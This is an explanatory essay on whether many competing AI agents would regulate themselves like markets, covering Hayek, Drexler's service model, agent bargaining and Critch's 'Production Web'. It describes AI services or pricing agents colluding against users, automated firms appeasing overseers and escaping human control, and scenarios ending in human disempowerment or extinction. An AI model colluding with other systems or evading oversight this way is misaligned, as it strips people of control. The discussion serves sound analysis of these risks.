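# Will Ecosystems of Many Competing AIs Regulate Themselves as Markets Do?

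## What is benign emergence, and why might AI ecosystems inherit it?

Benign emergence is order that arises from many separate decisions without a planner and leaves the people affected better off. The standard example is a market. A large city gets its bread each day without any office deciding how much it needs, because bakers, millers and hauliers run their own businesses and adjust to one another through prices. Companies now sell AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and take actions such as buying, negotiating or writing code. Some writers expect large populations of these agents to settle into a similar order, with competing systems holding one another in check roughly as competing firms do. Others expect competition among fast agents to gradually weaken human control, meaning people's continuing ability to understand, correct and redirect what AI systems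 collectively do.

Both camps picture a multipolar world, with many powerful AI systems or AI-equipped actors, none of which dominates the rest. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Raemon and Dakara define it as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which features it. In a unipolar world, one system or actor dominates. A multipolar world has no AI dictator by definition, but life in it could still go badly.

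### The invisible hand and dispersed knowledge

The best-known image of unplanned order is the invisible hand in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the natural ordering Tendency of Free Markets* reprints the sentence, in which a person who directs an industry so that its produce has the greatest value "intends only his own gain". An invisible hand leads that person to promote "an end which was no part of his intention". Smith wrote that this happens in many cases, not always. The image also doesn't explain how a baker who wants only to make money finds out what strangers need.

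Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central planner would need knowledge that does not exist in any one place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent lives almost entirely off temporary opportunities, and somebody in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle. Statistics cannot carry this knowledge to a planning board, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek would therefore leave decisions to the "man on the spot", although this man knows very little about the economy beyond his own surroundings.

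Prices fill that gap, as Hayek illustrates with tin. Suppose a source of tin fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A cannery responds by using less tin or switching to another material. Demand for that material rises, so its users economise too, and the effect spreads to substitutes for the substitutes and to everything made from tin. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin without anyone ordering them to. Hardly any of them know why it became scarce. They need to know only that it now costs more relative to the other things they use.

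Hayek claimed less for the price system than some of his admirers do. He thought its adjustments were probably never perfect, that it worked less well as prices grew more rigid, and that people were still far from making the best use of it.

The essay's explanation of stability also matters a good deal for AI. Hayek argued that human economies have too few elements for chance errors to cancel out, and that goods keep flowing because of "constant deliberate adjustments", with B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver. On this account, having many agents is not enough to make a system stable. Some of them have to notice the failure and have both the means and a reason to make up for it.

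Hayek argued that people stumbled on the price system and then built a civilisation that depends on it. He was answering critics who accused believers in the market of claiming that the system best suited to modern civilisation had, by some miracle, grown up by itself. If he was right, markets fit human life well partly because the two developed together over a long period, and a population of AI agents that is a few months old has no such history.

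### Agents and principals in late 2026

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The relationship is old (a house seller is an estate agent's principal), but until recently few people had an agent for everyday errands. That changed in September 2026, when Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent that it said "proactively helps people meet their goals" (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, though some may not use Muse regularly.

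OpenAI launched its rival agents, Dots, in the same month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them use. On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Parvez (2026) points out in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both companies' agents can also access users' logins and calendars.

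Business use is harder to measure because estimates depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. AI agents have spread much further in large companies than in the typical small one. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey, found that only 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026.

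Delegation can also decrease. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said that they let agents make certain changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a steep drop in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey, but it suggests that firms can take back authority they have given to agents.

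*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deployed systems, describes agents as increasingly able to do professional and personal tasks with limited human involvement. However, none of the adoption figures measure how often agents deal with other agents, which is the activity the dispute is about.

### Two meanings of "benign"

People who argue about whether AI ecosystems will turn out well often have different outcomes in mind. One is benign in the market sense, meaning that the market works, with stable prices close to cost, goods reaching the buyers who want them, and no crashes. The other is benign in the human sense, meaning that people keep control and share in the gains. An economy can be benign in the market sense without being benign in the human sense.

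Imagine that AI agents take over road freight in some region. Shippers' agents post loads, lorry owners' agents bid for them, and competition is so fierce that a trip that costs €100 to make sells for €102. As a market, this works well, with no shortages, price spikes or monopoly profits. But suppose that a dozen investors own the lorries, and that the former drivers have lost their wages and own no shares, so they have no income. Suppose also that the residents of one street want the night traffic gone. They have no say over it, because no official can work out which of several million tiny contracts produces the route, and any haulier who volunteers to take a longer one loses the next bid.

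An economist might reply that the night noise is an externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction that caused it, and that the market is therefore not working. That is a fair answer about the noise, but it doesn't address the drivers' loss, which came about through prices and wages in the ordinary way. The usual tests of efficiency take the distribution of ownership as given, so a market can pass them whether the lorries belong to twelve people or to everyone in the region.

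Conversely, a democracy that rations petrol in wartime has prices that bear little relation to cost, but its citizens remain in charge and share the available petrol.

Hayek's essay helps explain why the two meanings are so easily confused. He praised the price system because it lets society "dispense with the need of conscious control" over the whole. In a human market, people lose less by this than it might seem, because they still make all the individual decisions. Hayek counted their freedom to choose pursuits and use personal knowledge among the system's main merits. When AI agents make the decisions, the market still has no controller, but individual choice shrinks to whatever the principal asked for at the start. A record of human markets that were benign in both senses is therefore weaker evidence about agent markets than it first appears, and weakest on the human sense. That sense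 most concerns Andrew Critch and writers on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small, individually reasonable handovers to AI.

### The argument by analogy

Stripped down, the hopeful inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Markets, in which many parties decide separately, have produced good order that nobody planned.
2. Ecosystems of AI agents resemble markets.
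3. So ecosystems of AI agents will probably produce good order too.

Many people start from an analogy between AI ecosystems and human markets, though more careful optimists, such as Eric Drexler and Séb Krier, give reasons beyond it. Arguing from analogy is respectable, and AI agents already share several obvious features with market participants. They are numerous, serve different principals, and pay prices. It is much less clear that they share the features that made human markets turn out well, and the strength of the analogy depends on whether they do.

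One option is to treat the first two premises as the source of a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at evidence specific to the case. People often get a prior from a comparison class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes they already know. If eight in ten members of the class turned out well, 80% is a natural starting point.

The choice of class can matter more than the evidence that comes afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person's class gives an 80% chance of a benign outcome, or odds of 4 to 1 for, and another's gives 20%, or 4 to 1 against. Both then read about an experiment whose result is twice as likely if AI ecosystems are benign as if they are not. This result doubles each person's odds of a benign outcome, moving the first to 8 to 1 for, or about 89%, and the second to 2 to 1 against, or about 33%. Both have reasoned correctly from the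 same evidence, but they still disagree about what to expect.

At least four classes could be the right one. Markets with courts and regulators have the best record, and they are what most people picture when they praise markets. But that record depends partly on the courts and regulators, which legislators set up on purpose. Anyone who uses it as evidence about AI would need to explain what will do their job. Unregulated markets seem to have a more mixed record. People manage to trade without a state behind them, but they also suffer fraud, cartels and bank runs.

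Arms races also emerge without anyone planning them. Each side responds sensibly to the other, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. Because the contestants have no customer to please, arms races are a closer match for states racing to field military AI than for two competing shopping assistants. Biological evolution has produced far more unplanned order than any economy, but nothing in the process makes that order good for the creatures living in it. For example, a parasite can be as finely adapted as the host it harms.

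There is no need to pick one class and discard the rest. "AI ecosystem" covers a lot, and some parts of it will resemble retail while others resemble an arms race, so a sensible prior would be some mixture. It would also be wide, since nobody has a tally of outcomes for any of the four classes that would justify a precise figure. A more promising approach is to ask what the favourable classes have that the others lack. Four conditions seem to account for most of the difference:

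- Correction has to come fast enough to matter, so that someone can stop a failure before the harm has spread.
- Decisions have to be independent, so that one agent's mistake is not every agent's mistake at the same moment.
- Rules have to be enforceable, so that those who cheat or injure outsiders bear the cost.
- Human customers have to do the selecting, so that the systems which spread are the ones that serve people.

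### Designed and accidental agent economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if someone built it for a purpose, or emergent if it developed as a by-product of adoption. Permeability is the extent to which events in the agent economy affect the human economy and vice versa.

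| | Permeable to the human economy | Largely impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents spend their users' money in ordinary shops and markets | Agents trade mainly with each other because dealing with humans is awkward |
| **Intentional** | A designed agent market with controlled exchange into ordinary money | A sealed test market for experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the default outcome to be the top left cell, a vast, permeable agent economy that arises by accident. In the extreme case, agents simply take part in the existing economy. Muse and Dots fit this description fairly well. Neither came with a purpose-built market, and Dots buy things through whatever accounts their users connect.

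Moving out of that cell is hard because permeability depends on what everyone does, and no single actor sets it. A company that sealed its own agents off from ordinary shops would presumably just have a less useful product. Tomašev and colleagues also call permeability the critical and controllable design variable, which is slightly at odds with this. A government, or an industry acting together, may be able to control it, but a firm acting alone hardly could.

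Their example of a holiday booking shows what they hope to gain. Two agents, each acting for a different user, want the same accommodation on the same date. One user cares most about being near the beach and the other about public transport, and each agent also knows what else its user has asked for. One agent gives way in exchange for virtual currency, which it can then spend on a request that matters more to its user. This illustrates Hayek's argument, because each agent holds local knowledge that no planner has, and a payment is enough to coordinate them.

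Whether both users benefit from such dealings depends on how capable their agents are. Preliminary studies cited by Tomašev and colleagues found that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Agents may also bargain at very high frequency, so small advantages could add up over many transactions. The market would still clear, but the gains would go to whoever could afford the best agent, so the outcome could be good in the market sense but not in the human sense.

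As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's proposal that people bid for resources from equal starting budgets. Every user's agent would receive the same amount of virtual currency. The outcome would count as fair if it passed the "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer another's bundle of resources and leftover currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a better agent can bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that people who have no agent, or do not want one, are left out unless someone adds a further mechanism for them.

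Their other main worry is stability. They compare agent markets with high-frequency share trading, where algorithms already act faster than people can react, and with the flash crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse usually blamed on automated trading. In a permeable economy that nobody designed, a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy. A separate currency for agents might insulate the human economy, but only partly, since a completely sealed agent economy would be useless.

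They still see value in markets. They argue that weighing everyone's preferences at a single point of coordination would easily exceed its capacity, and they cite a traffic-control study in which decentralised competition was essential for the best overall result. But they hold that markets need suitable regulation to work as intended, and much of what they propose resembles ordinary market regulation: verifiable identities and track records for agents, automated overseers, and regulators who can revoke an agent's credentials and expel it from the network. They think AI agents can belong to the same favourable comparison class as human markets, provided that somebody builds the institutions that put human markets there.

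## Why do some people expect competing AI services to keep one another in check?

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that companies make and sell AI as services, such as translation, image recognition and search. Each service has a bounded task, with a known kind of input, a known kind of output and an end point. He was replying to writers on AI risk, who had long pictured a single machine that would rewrite its own code, outgrow human control and pursue some goal of its own. Drexler expected services to multiply until they covered every task that people want done, including developing new services. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection, much as an economy can build an airliner although nobody in it could build one alone.

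Drexler's main example is translation. A perfect translator would need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. Developers who train it for quality and low cost penalise any computation used for anything else. Drexler concluded that a system can know an enormous amount about the world without having any plans for it.

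Drexler also did not think that rapid progress requires a self-improving machine. Under CAIS, separate services carry out AI research and development, so a translation service doesn't contain an AI laboratory, just as a car doesn't contain a car factory. If such services can already supply everything customers will pay for, a self-modifying agent adds risk but little benefit. Drexler thought that people would probably build one anyway unless someone actively stopped them, because they are drawn to the idea. He hoped that capable AI security services would exist by then to contain it.

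Having many separate services also makes competition useful for safety. Engineers who design something complicated often ask for several proposals, send them to reviewers, and get a "red team" to attack the result. These checks work only if the parties are independent of each other. A customer with many AI services can compare their answers, choose between them, and use one to look for faults in another's work, whereas the owner of one all-purpose machine has to trust whatever it produces.

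### Why the critics might not collude

The services might, of course, gang up on their users instead. Drexler answered that collusion is fragile, and he listed the conditions that help or hinder it:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The rest can carry on | The scheme fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
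| Type of decision | Repeated, and visible to all | One-off, and mostly hidden |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Systems know little about each other's situation |

He argued that anyone who wants good answers will tend to build from the right-hand column anyway. They will ask several different systems for proposals and several others for criticism, since any one critic can expose a lie. They will use fixed copies that keep no memory of earlier problems, and give each copy only the information it needs. Adding more untrusted components to such a system can make it more trustworthy.

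This is a good argument about question-answering systems that somebody has arranged for the purpose, but nobody arranges a market. Suppose four online shops sell most of the printers in a country, and all four let AI agents set their prices. There are few sellers, they can see one another's prices, and they may well run similar software, so three of the five rows favour collusion. One row still favours the buyers, because a single shop can undermine collusion by cutting its prices. Drexler's list therefore gives no general assurance about AI markets, but it helps identify which of them are at risk.

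He also did not think that competition always makes services good for their users. Companies competing for market share might develop systems that please people while harming them, as they already do with news that spreads regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. He warned that linked services might come to behave like a single agent without anyone intending it, and that people might deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

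### Who makes the decisions

Even if services checked each other's work well, people could lose control of what the work was for. Drexler thought that competition would put little pressure on people to give up strategic decisions. He accepted that anyone who declines to let AI take control may lose in fast contests such as missile defence and share trading, but in strategy, quality matters more than speed. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also list excellent options, and even a hurried person can pick one. He therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forced them out.

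Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, was less sure. He asked what happens when a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it. The executive then only slows things down, so the company has a reason to manage without one and may give the combined system an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. This is a significant concession because ordinary commercial pressure could produce the scenario without any AI going rogue.

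*Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026), which sums up two years of articles, gives a fuller account of how people might stay in charge. It treats AI as a resource instead of an entity, and models its use on how institutions run projects such as moon landings. In this scheme, competing models draft plans and criticise each other's drafts. People choose among the plans, with AI advisers to point out problems. Specialised systems then carry out limited pieces of work on fixed budgets, while others assess the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler again considers collusion unlikely, because the architecture gives systems opposed roles and different training, and limits how they communicate.

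Drexler thinks AI can fit into such a structure because developers select models for performing tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for surviving. A model can reason about self-preservation even though nobody made survival its objective. Drexler considers deceptive models and human misuse real risks, but regards them as problems for engineers and governments rather than inevitable results of high capability.

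This shows that a safe arrangement is possible, but not that competition would select it. A company that keeps people at the choosing stage works more slowly and has to pay their salaries, and nothing in the framework makes its rivals do the same. Drexler presents the essay as preparation for choices that people might make, not as a prediction. That puts him closer to Tomašev and colleagues, who want someone to design the agent economy, than to anyone who expects good order to emerge without design.

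The framework also deals with arms races, one of the less encouraging comparison classes for AI. Drexler argues that rivals have less reason to gamble when AI could make all of them vastly richer. He assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of resources is worth the same to whoever gets it. Take two equal powers. If they cooperate, total resources grow by a factor of *G* and each gets half. If one of them races, it either ends up with 90% of the larger total or wrecks the expansion and keeps only what it has today. With a probability *p* of success, racing pays if

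*p* ln(0.9*G*) + (1 − *p*) ln(0.5) > ln(0.5*G*), which simplifies to *p* > ln(*G*) / ln(1.8*G*).

The racer needs about an 80% chance of winning for tenfold growth, and about 92% for thousandfold growth. (The set-up is invented, but the utility assumption is Drexler's.) So abundance makes racing less attractive, but a government that felt sure of winning would still race. Drexler replies that no government can have good grounds for feeling sure. He also admits that abundance does not address the fear of attack, and proposes verification and large-scale defensive systems for that.

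### Could one system run away from the rest?

These checks all need several systems of roughly comparable ability. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson gives an economist's reasons to expect such systems. He sees the fear of one all-powerful AI as a mistake similar to Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry and that the monopolists would then merge. Many people still find that prediction plausible, but according to Hanson, most scholars today do not think that firms would become huge even without regulation.

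Hanson's argument concerns two kinds of lumpiness. Innovation is lumpy if a single advance can put its owner far ahead of everyone else, which he thinks rarely happens. Tasks are lumpy if splitting them between suppliers wastes a lot of effort, a question economists have long studied under the name "make or buy". A firm does better to make something itself when it has to fit closely with the firm's core decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise buying is usually cheaper, which keeps firms from growing without limit. Hanson expects AI services to follow the same pattern. He suggests that people who worry about size start by addressing policies that favour large technology firms, such as regulation with high fixed compliance costs and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

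Ngo doubted that tasks split so easily. To write his review, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and kept updating as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He also argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent. Rohin Shah, another reviewer whom Hanson quotes, expected that once somebody could build a single agent, it would outperform a collection of services at most tasks.

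Foundation models have strengthened this objection. Developers train one of these large models once on broad data and then adapt it to many jobs. Many readers took Drexler to expect a separately trained model for each job, and he did ask why anyone would see a compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system to converse, drive and do AI research. Cost turned out to be one advantage. Suppose a general model costs €10 billion to train and €10 million to adapt to each job. The first job then costs €10.01 billion, but the next hundred together cost only €1 billion. Many services therefore become possible at about the same time, and only a few companies can afford to supply the underlying model. Progress is thus more concentrated, both in time and among companies, than Hanson's argument suggests.

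Drexler can reasonably reply that a thousand services on one base model still count as a thousand services, because he defined a service by what it does and not by how developers build it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also cites the spread of compound systems, in which several components share the work, as a sign that AI is moving in the direction he described. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, adds that running a very general model for every small job is expensive. He expects companies to compress and specialise their models, which would produce a variety of models derived from a few originals.

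This defence doesn't restore the critics' independence. If the proposer and the reviewer are one model with different instructions, they may share the same blind spots. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that because all copies of GPT-4 had the same values and memories, the world had only a handful of AIs in the sense that matters. Another replied that GPT-4 was still just a bounded service, which did not plot with its copies to achieve long-term goals. That reply is less convincing now, because companies also sell agents. A third participant had noticed that GPT-4 could spot its own rule-breaking output when a fresh session saw the text without the prompt that had caused it. So even a copy can provide some check, though the same person thought the checker should ideally come from a different developer.

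### Bargaining over the fumes

A service can pass every check and still harm people who never bought it. A competent delivery company, for example, may fill a residential street with diesel fumes. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could settle many such conflicts by bargaining.

Krier builds on Ronald Coase, an economist who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. Suppose a company saves €4 by sending its truck down a residential street instead of on a detour, but the fumes do €6 of harm to the residents. If the residents have a right to clean air, the company would have to pay them at least €6 to save €4, so the truck takes the detour. If the company has a right to use the street, the residents will pay it €5 to stay away, and the truck again takes the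 detour. However, this second deal benefits the two sides by only €2 in total. If finding each other, agreeing on terms and enforcing the agreement costs more than that, there will be no deal and the truck will use the street. Krier thinks AI agents could massively reduce these transaction costs.

In Krier's version, every resident has a personal advocate agent. The agent for a family whose child has asthma quotes a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. The truck's agent instantly works out whether to pay this "clean air fee" or take another route. When a neighbour goes into labour and needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents lower the price. A blanket ban would treat essential and frivolous trips alike. Like Hayek, Krier wants to use local knowledge that no planner has.

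People can abuse a right to refuse, as when a developer needs every homeowner's consent and one of them demands a fortune. Krier suggests the owners pool their agents in a club. Each owner privately enters a minimum, the software makes the developer a single offer, and everybody receives the same price. He says honesty would then be each owner's best strategy, which seems too strong. If every owner must agree and all receive the same price, the one with the highest minimum sets it and can push it up by exaggerating. His other safeguard looks better, because owners would regularly pay tax on whatever value they claim, so exaggerating would raise their tax.

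Krier wants limits on how far agents obey their users, and he describes three nested layers. The outermost is the law, which stops an agent from helping with fraud or a bioweapon even if its user wants it to. Inside the law, companies compete to provide agents on their own terms, and customers who dislike one company's rules can go to another. At the centre is the user, whose interests the agent pursues within those limits. Krier relies mainly on competition to make agents loyal. He expects switching to be so easy that users soon abandon an agent that exploits them. That prediction about customer behaviour needs its own evidence.

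Krier also makes three concessions that limit how far his system can regulate itself. First, somebody has to choose the starting rights. He calls this a constitutional choice and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. In the example, the truck takes the detour either way, but the choice determines whether the company or the residents pay for it. If the residents are too poor to offer €5, the route may change too. Second, the state must enforce the deals, since a company might promise the clean-air fee and then refuse to pay. Third, bargaining is useless against someone who wants to release a pathogen. Krier argues that the state must prohibit catastrophic harms outright because nobody can put a price on them.

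These concessions make the claim more plausible but much narrower. Agents would handle everyday conflicts within a framework that political institutions maintain. Krier himself describes current political systems as slow, captured and dysfunctional. He expects agents to improve them through automated audits and continuous consultation, but the governments that most need these reforms may be especially unwilling to adopt them.

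Easier bargaining also leaves some losses uncompensated. In the road freight example, residents kept awake by the lorries could at last charge for the noise, but drivers who lost their jobs could not charge anyone, because nobody needs their permission to stop hiring them. Krier proposes vouchers for agents or computing time so that poor people can bargain too. This is sensible, but the vouchers would be of limited use to people who have nothing to sell.

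### What shoppers gain, and what gets in the way

The gains look most solid in ordinary shopping. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes them in some detail. For instance, many people pick a phone contract that doesn't suit their usage, and phone companies profit from the mistake. An agent that compared every contract would prevent this. Agents can also be more patient than people, who usually want to get a negotiation over with. An agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it can hold many negotiations at once, or start bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

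A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could commit their AI agents in advance to ask every legal question, so that asking about leave would reveal nothing about the applicant.

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, made a related argument in October 2026, in remarks published in *The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026). He argues that companies can put far more thought into a sale than their customers can. His example is the insurance that firms offer at the end of a booking, typically at well above the price of a regular policy. He expects personal agents to narrow this gap. If people always spent at least ten hours researching a purchase, he concludes, companies would gain more from improving their products. He is unsure who would be better off overall, since customers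 who forget to cancel subscriptions now subsidise those who remember. He also says that much of his argument assumes agents will be on the consumer's side.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent will often work more smoothly, but may steer the user towards whatever suits the platform. The user's own agent acts more in the user's interest, but only works if the platform lets it in. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on their paper, Rothschild warns that platforms could restrict how agents communicate, which would keep switching costs high and let the platforms capture much of the benefit. The easy switching that Krier describes therefore depends partly on companies that have good reason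 to prevent it.

AI agents can get in each other's way even when each serves its user loyally. One person who uses AI to write tailored job applications has an advantage, but when everyone does it, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion, and it is an externality, like the lorries' noise at night.

Employers lose information as well as time. A careful application used to take effort, which showed that the applicant wanted that particular job. A reader commenting on Krier's essay argued that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them reveals something about a person's preferences or abilities. The same reader had been impressed by an AI interviewer and thought such tools might make up for the lost information, so the net effect was unclear. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms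 to make some actions costly again, perhaps by charging for each post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets its customers charge AI agents that crawl their pages. If this is right, an economy of AI agents will need some of the friction that agents remove in order to work well, and someone will have to decide how much.

Sellers will adapt too. They may make prices harder to compare, or use what they learn about each customer to charge higher prices to those who will pay them. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question.

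### Bargaining gets cheaper for cartels as well

Krier gives the attractive example of a factory that wants to increase its emissions. The AI agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a single price for accepting the pollution. He compares this to a digital union. But a cartel needs the same abilities, since its members also have to find each other, agree on a price and stick to it. Transaction costs have always made it hard for neighbours to organise and for sellers to conspire. Markets usually have far fewer sellers than buyers, so sellers may find it easier to use AI agents to coordinate.

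Cowen expects suppliers to try to collude. He thinks the law may have no simple answer, because outsiders will struggle to understand what the agents are doing and the merchants may not have intended to collude. He also thinks collusion tends to be unstable, so some prices may climb for a while and then fall suddenly when the arrangement breaks down or a new competitor arrives. This is reasoning rather than data, but it fits the printer example, in which the buyers' best hope was a single defector.

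Krier wants large offers to be public and open to audit, which would help investigators. But he also wants agents to keep their users' underlying preferences private. An investigator might then see that forty sellers' agents had settled on the same price but be unable to find out why.

### What the optimistic case assumes

For competing AI services to keep one another in check, and for people to benefit, most of the following would have to be true:

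- Bounded services can do most valuable work nearly as well as one open-ended agent, so companies have little reason to build the agent.
- Several developers stay close to the frontier despite the cost of training foundation models.
- Services that share a base model still make different mistakes, and expose each other's.
- Organisations keep people in charge of strategy even when this makes them slower than their rivals.
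- Users can tell when an agent is working against them, and they leave it.
- Platforms admit agents that they do not own.
- Agents save people more in transaction costs than they impose through congestion, confusing prices and lost signals.
- Cheap coordination helps scattered buyers and residents more than it helps sellers.
- Courts, or something that does their job, can work out who is behind an agent and make them pay.
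- Governments can revise starting rights and block catastrophic uses about as fast as agents create new conflicts.

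## How could competition take control from people without any AI seizing it?

Organisations may not keep people in charge of strategy if this makes them slower than their rivals. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories in which this leads to human extinction, although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. He wanted readers to focus less on culprits and more on what he called robust agent-agnostic processes, which are social processes that continue whichever people, companies or machines carry out their steps.

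Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust, because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, because whoever is in front chooses the way, and different people may be in front at different times. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one friend away from the restaurant. Critch thought some dangerous processes involving AI might work the same way. Aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not stop them, and might be harder than changing the structure that all the companies operate in.

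### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with several technology companies selling software that analyses a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and even help resolve conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Firms that hold back begin to fall behind their competitors, so they face strong pressure to automate too.

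The most automated firms can negotiate and close deals faster than anyone else, and they develop a small economy of their own. This economy includes construction, materials, property and utility companies, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these firms can operate without outside input. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful and very cheap.

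Banks run by people are now too slow for these firms, so the firms pay each other in digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members worry, but cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or appeasing them. Lawyers struggle to build a case, because a competition case depends on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, people rely on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended factories. The firms no longer have any reason to please people. They gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

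Critch then retold the story with different details:

| Version | What starts it | Why banks and governments fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Software that manages staff | Firms abandon banks for digital currencies |
| Engineering first | Software that writes code from plain instructions | The same |
| Banks adapt | Software that manages staff | Some banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relax theirs or lose influence |
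| Fast version | Free software for building organisations that bargain by themselves | Within 150 days these organisations have deals with almost every major company, and they look beneficial |

In every version, firms automate more, people control less, and eventually nobody is left. Critch made a similar point about war. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each threatens all-out retaliation. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other, people have public orders to retaliate when it reports an attack. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions, because both countries rely on deterring threats with threats.

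### Why stopping one firm would not stop the process

Critch suggested that a control loop makes a process robust by keeping it on course. A thermostat, for example, warms a room back up whether the cold came in through a window or a door. In his account, competitive pressure keeps an economy moving towards faster production by eliminating slower methods, including people.

Road freight illustrates how this might work. Suppose a haulier's directors no longer understand its contracts, so they have a person approve each one. Its bids then arrive late, and other hauliers win the loads. Other hauliers also take the loads if the authorities close a firm whose AI has behaved badly. Making one firm's AI perfectly faithful changes little, because a faithful AI would have to tell the directors that their caution was losing them business. In each case, the region's freight ends up almost as automated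 as before.

Critch wanted alignment to give AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people. He also wanted less competitive pressure and more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. He considered both kinds of intervention valuable and arguably necessary, but acknowledged that somebody still has to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

He also thinks some agent-agnostic processes are good. He endorsed a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI, so that oversight keeps pace with the technology. Hayek's tin market seems to fit the definition too, because it doesn't matter which cannery economises first, and a cannery that ignores the price loses money. So a process can be very hard to stop and still do people a lot of good. Critch worries about the Production Web because its pressure rewards speed, and people are slow.

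A reader commenting on the post objected that almost all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. In practice, big companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a product. This weakens the story, but it is also a problem for people who rely on competition to keep AI safe, because companies that face less competition have more room to keep people in control. A dominant haulier with comfortable profits can afford to have people approve its contracts, while one that makes €2 on a €100 trip probably can't.

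The blogger Scott Alexander explored similar ideas earlier. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he described traps in which competitors keep sacrificing some other value for an advantage until that value is gone. He argued that technology would weaken what holds such traps back, including spare resources and coordination. His *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software, comes to be owned by an automated fund, and ends up making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms.

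### When institutions stop needing people

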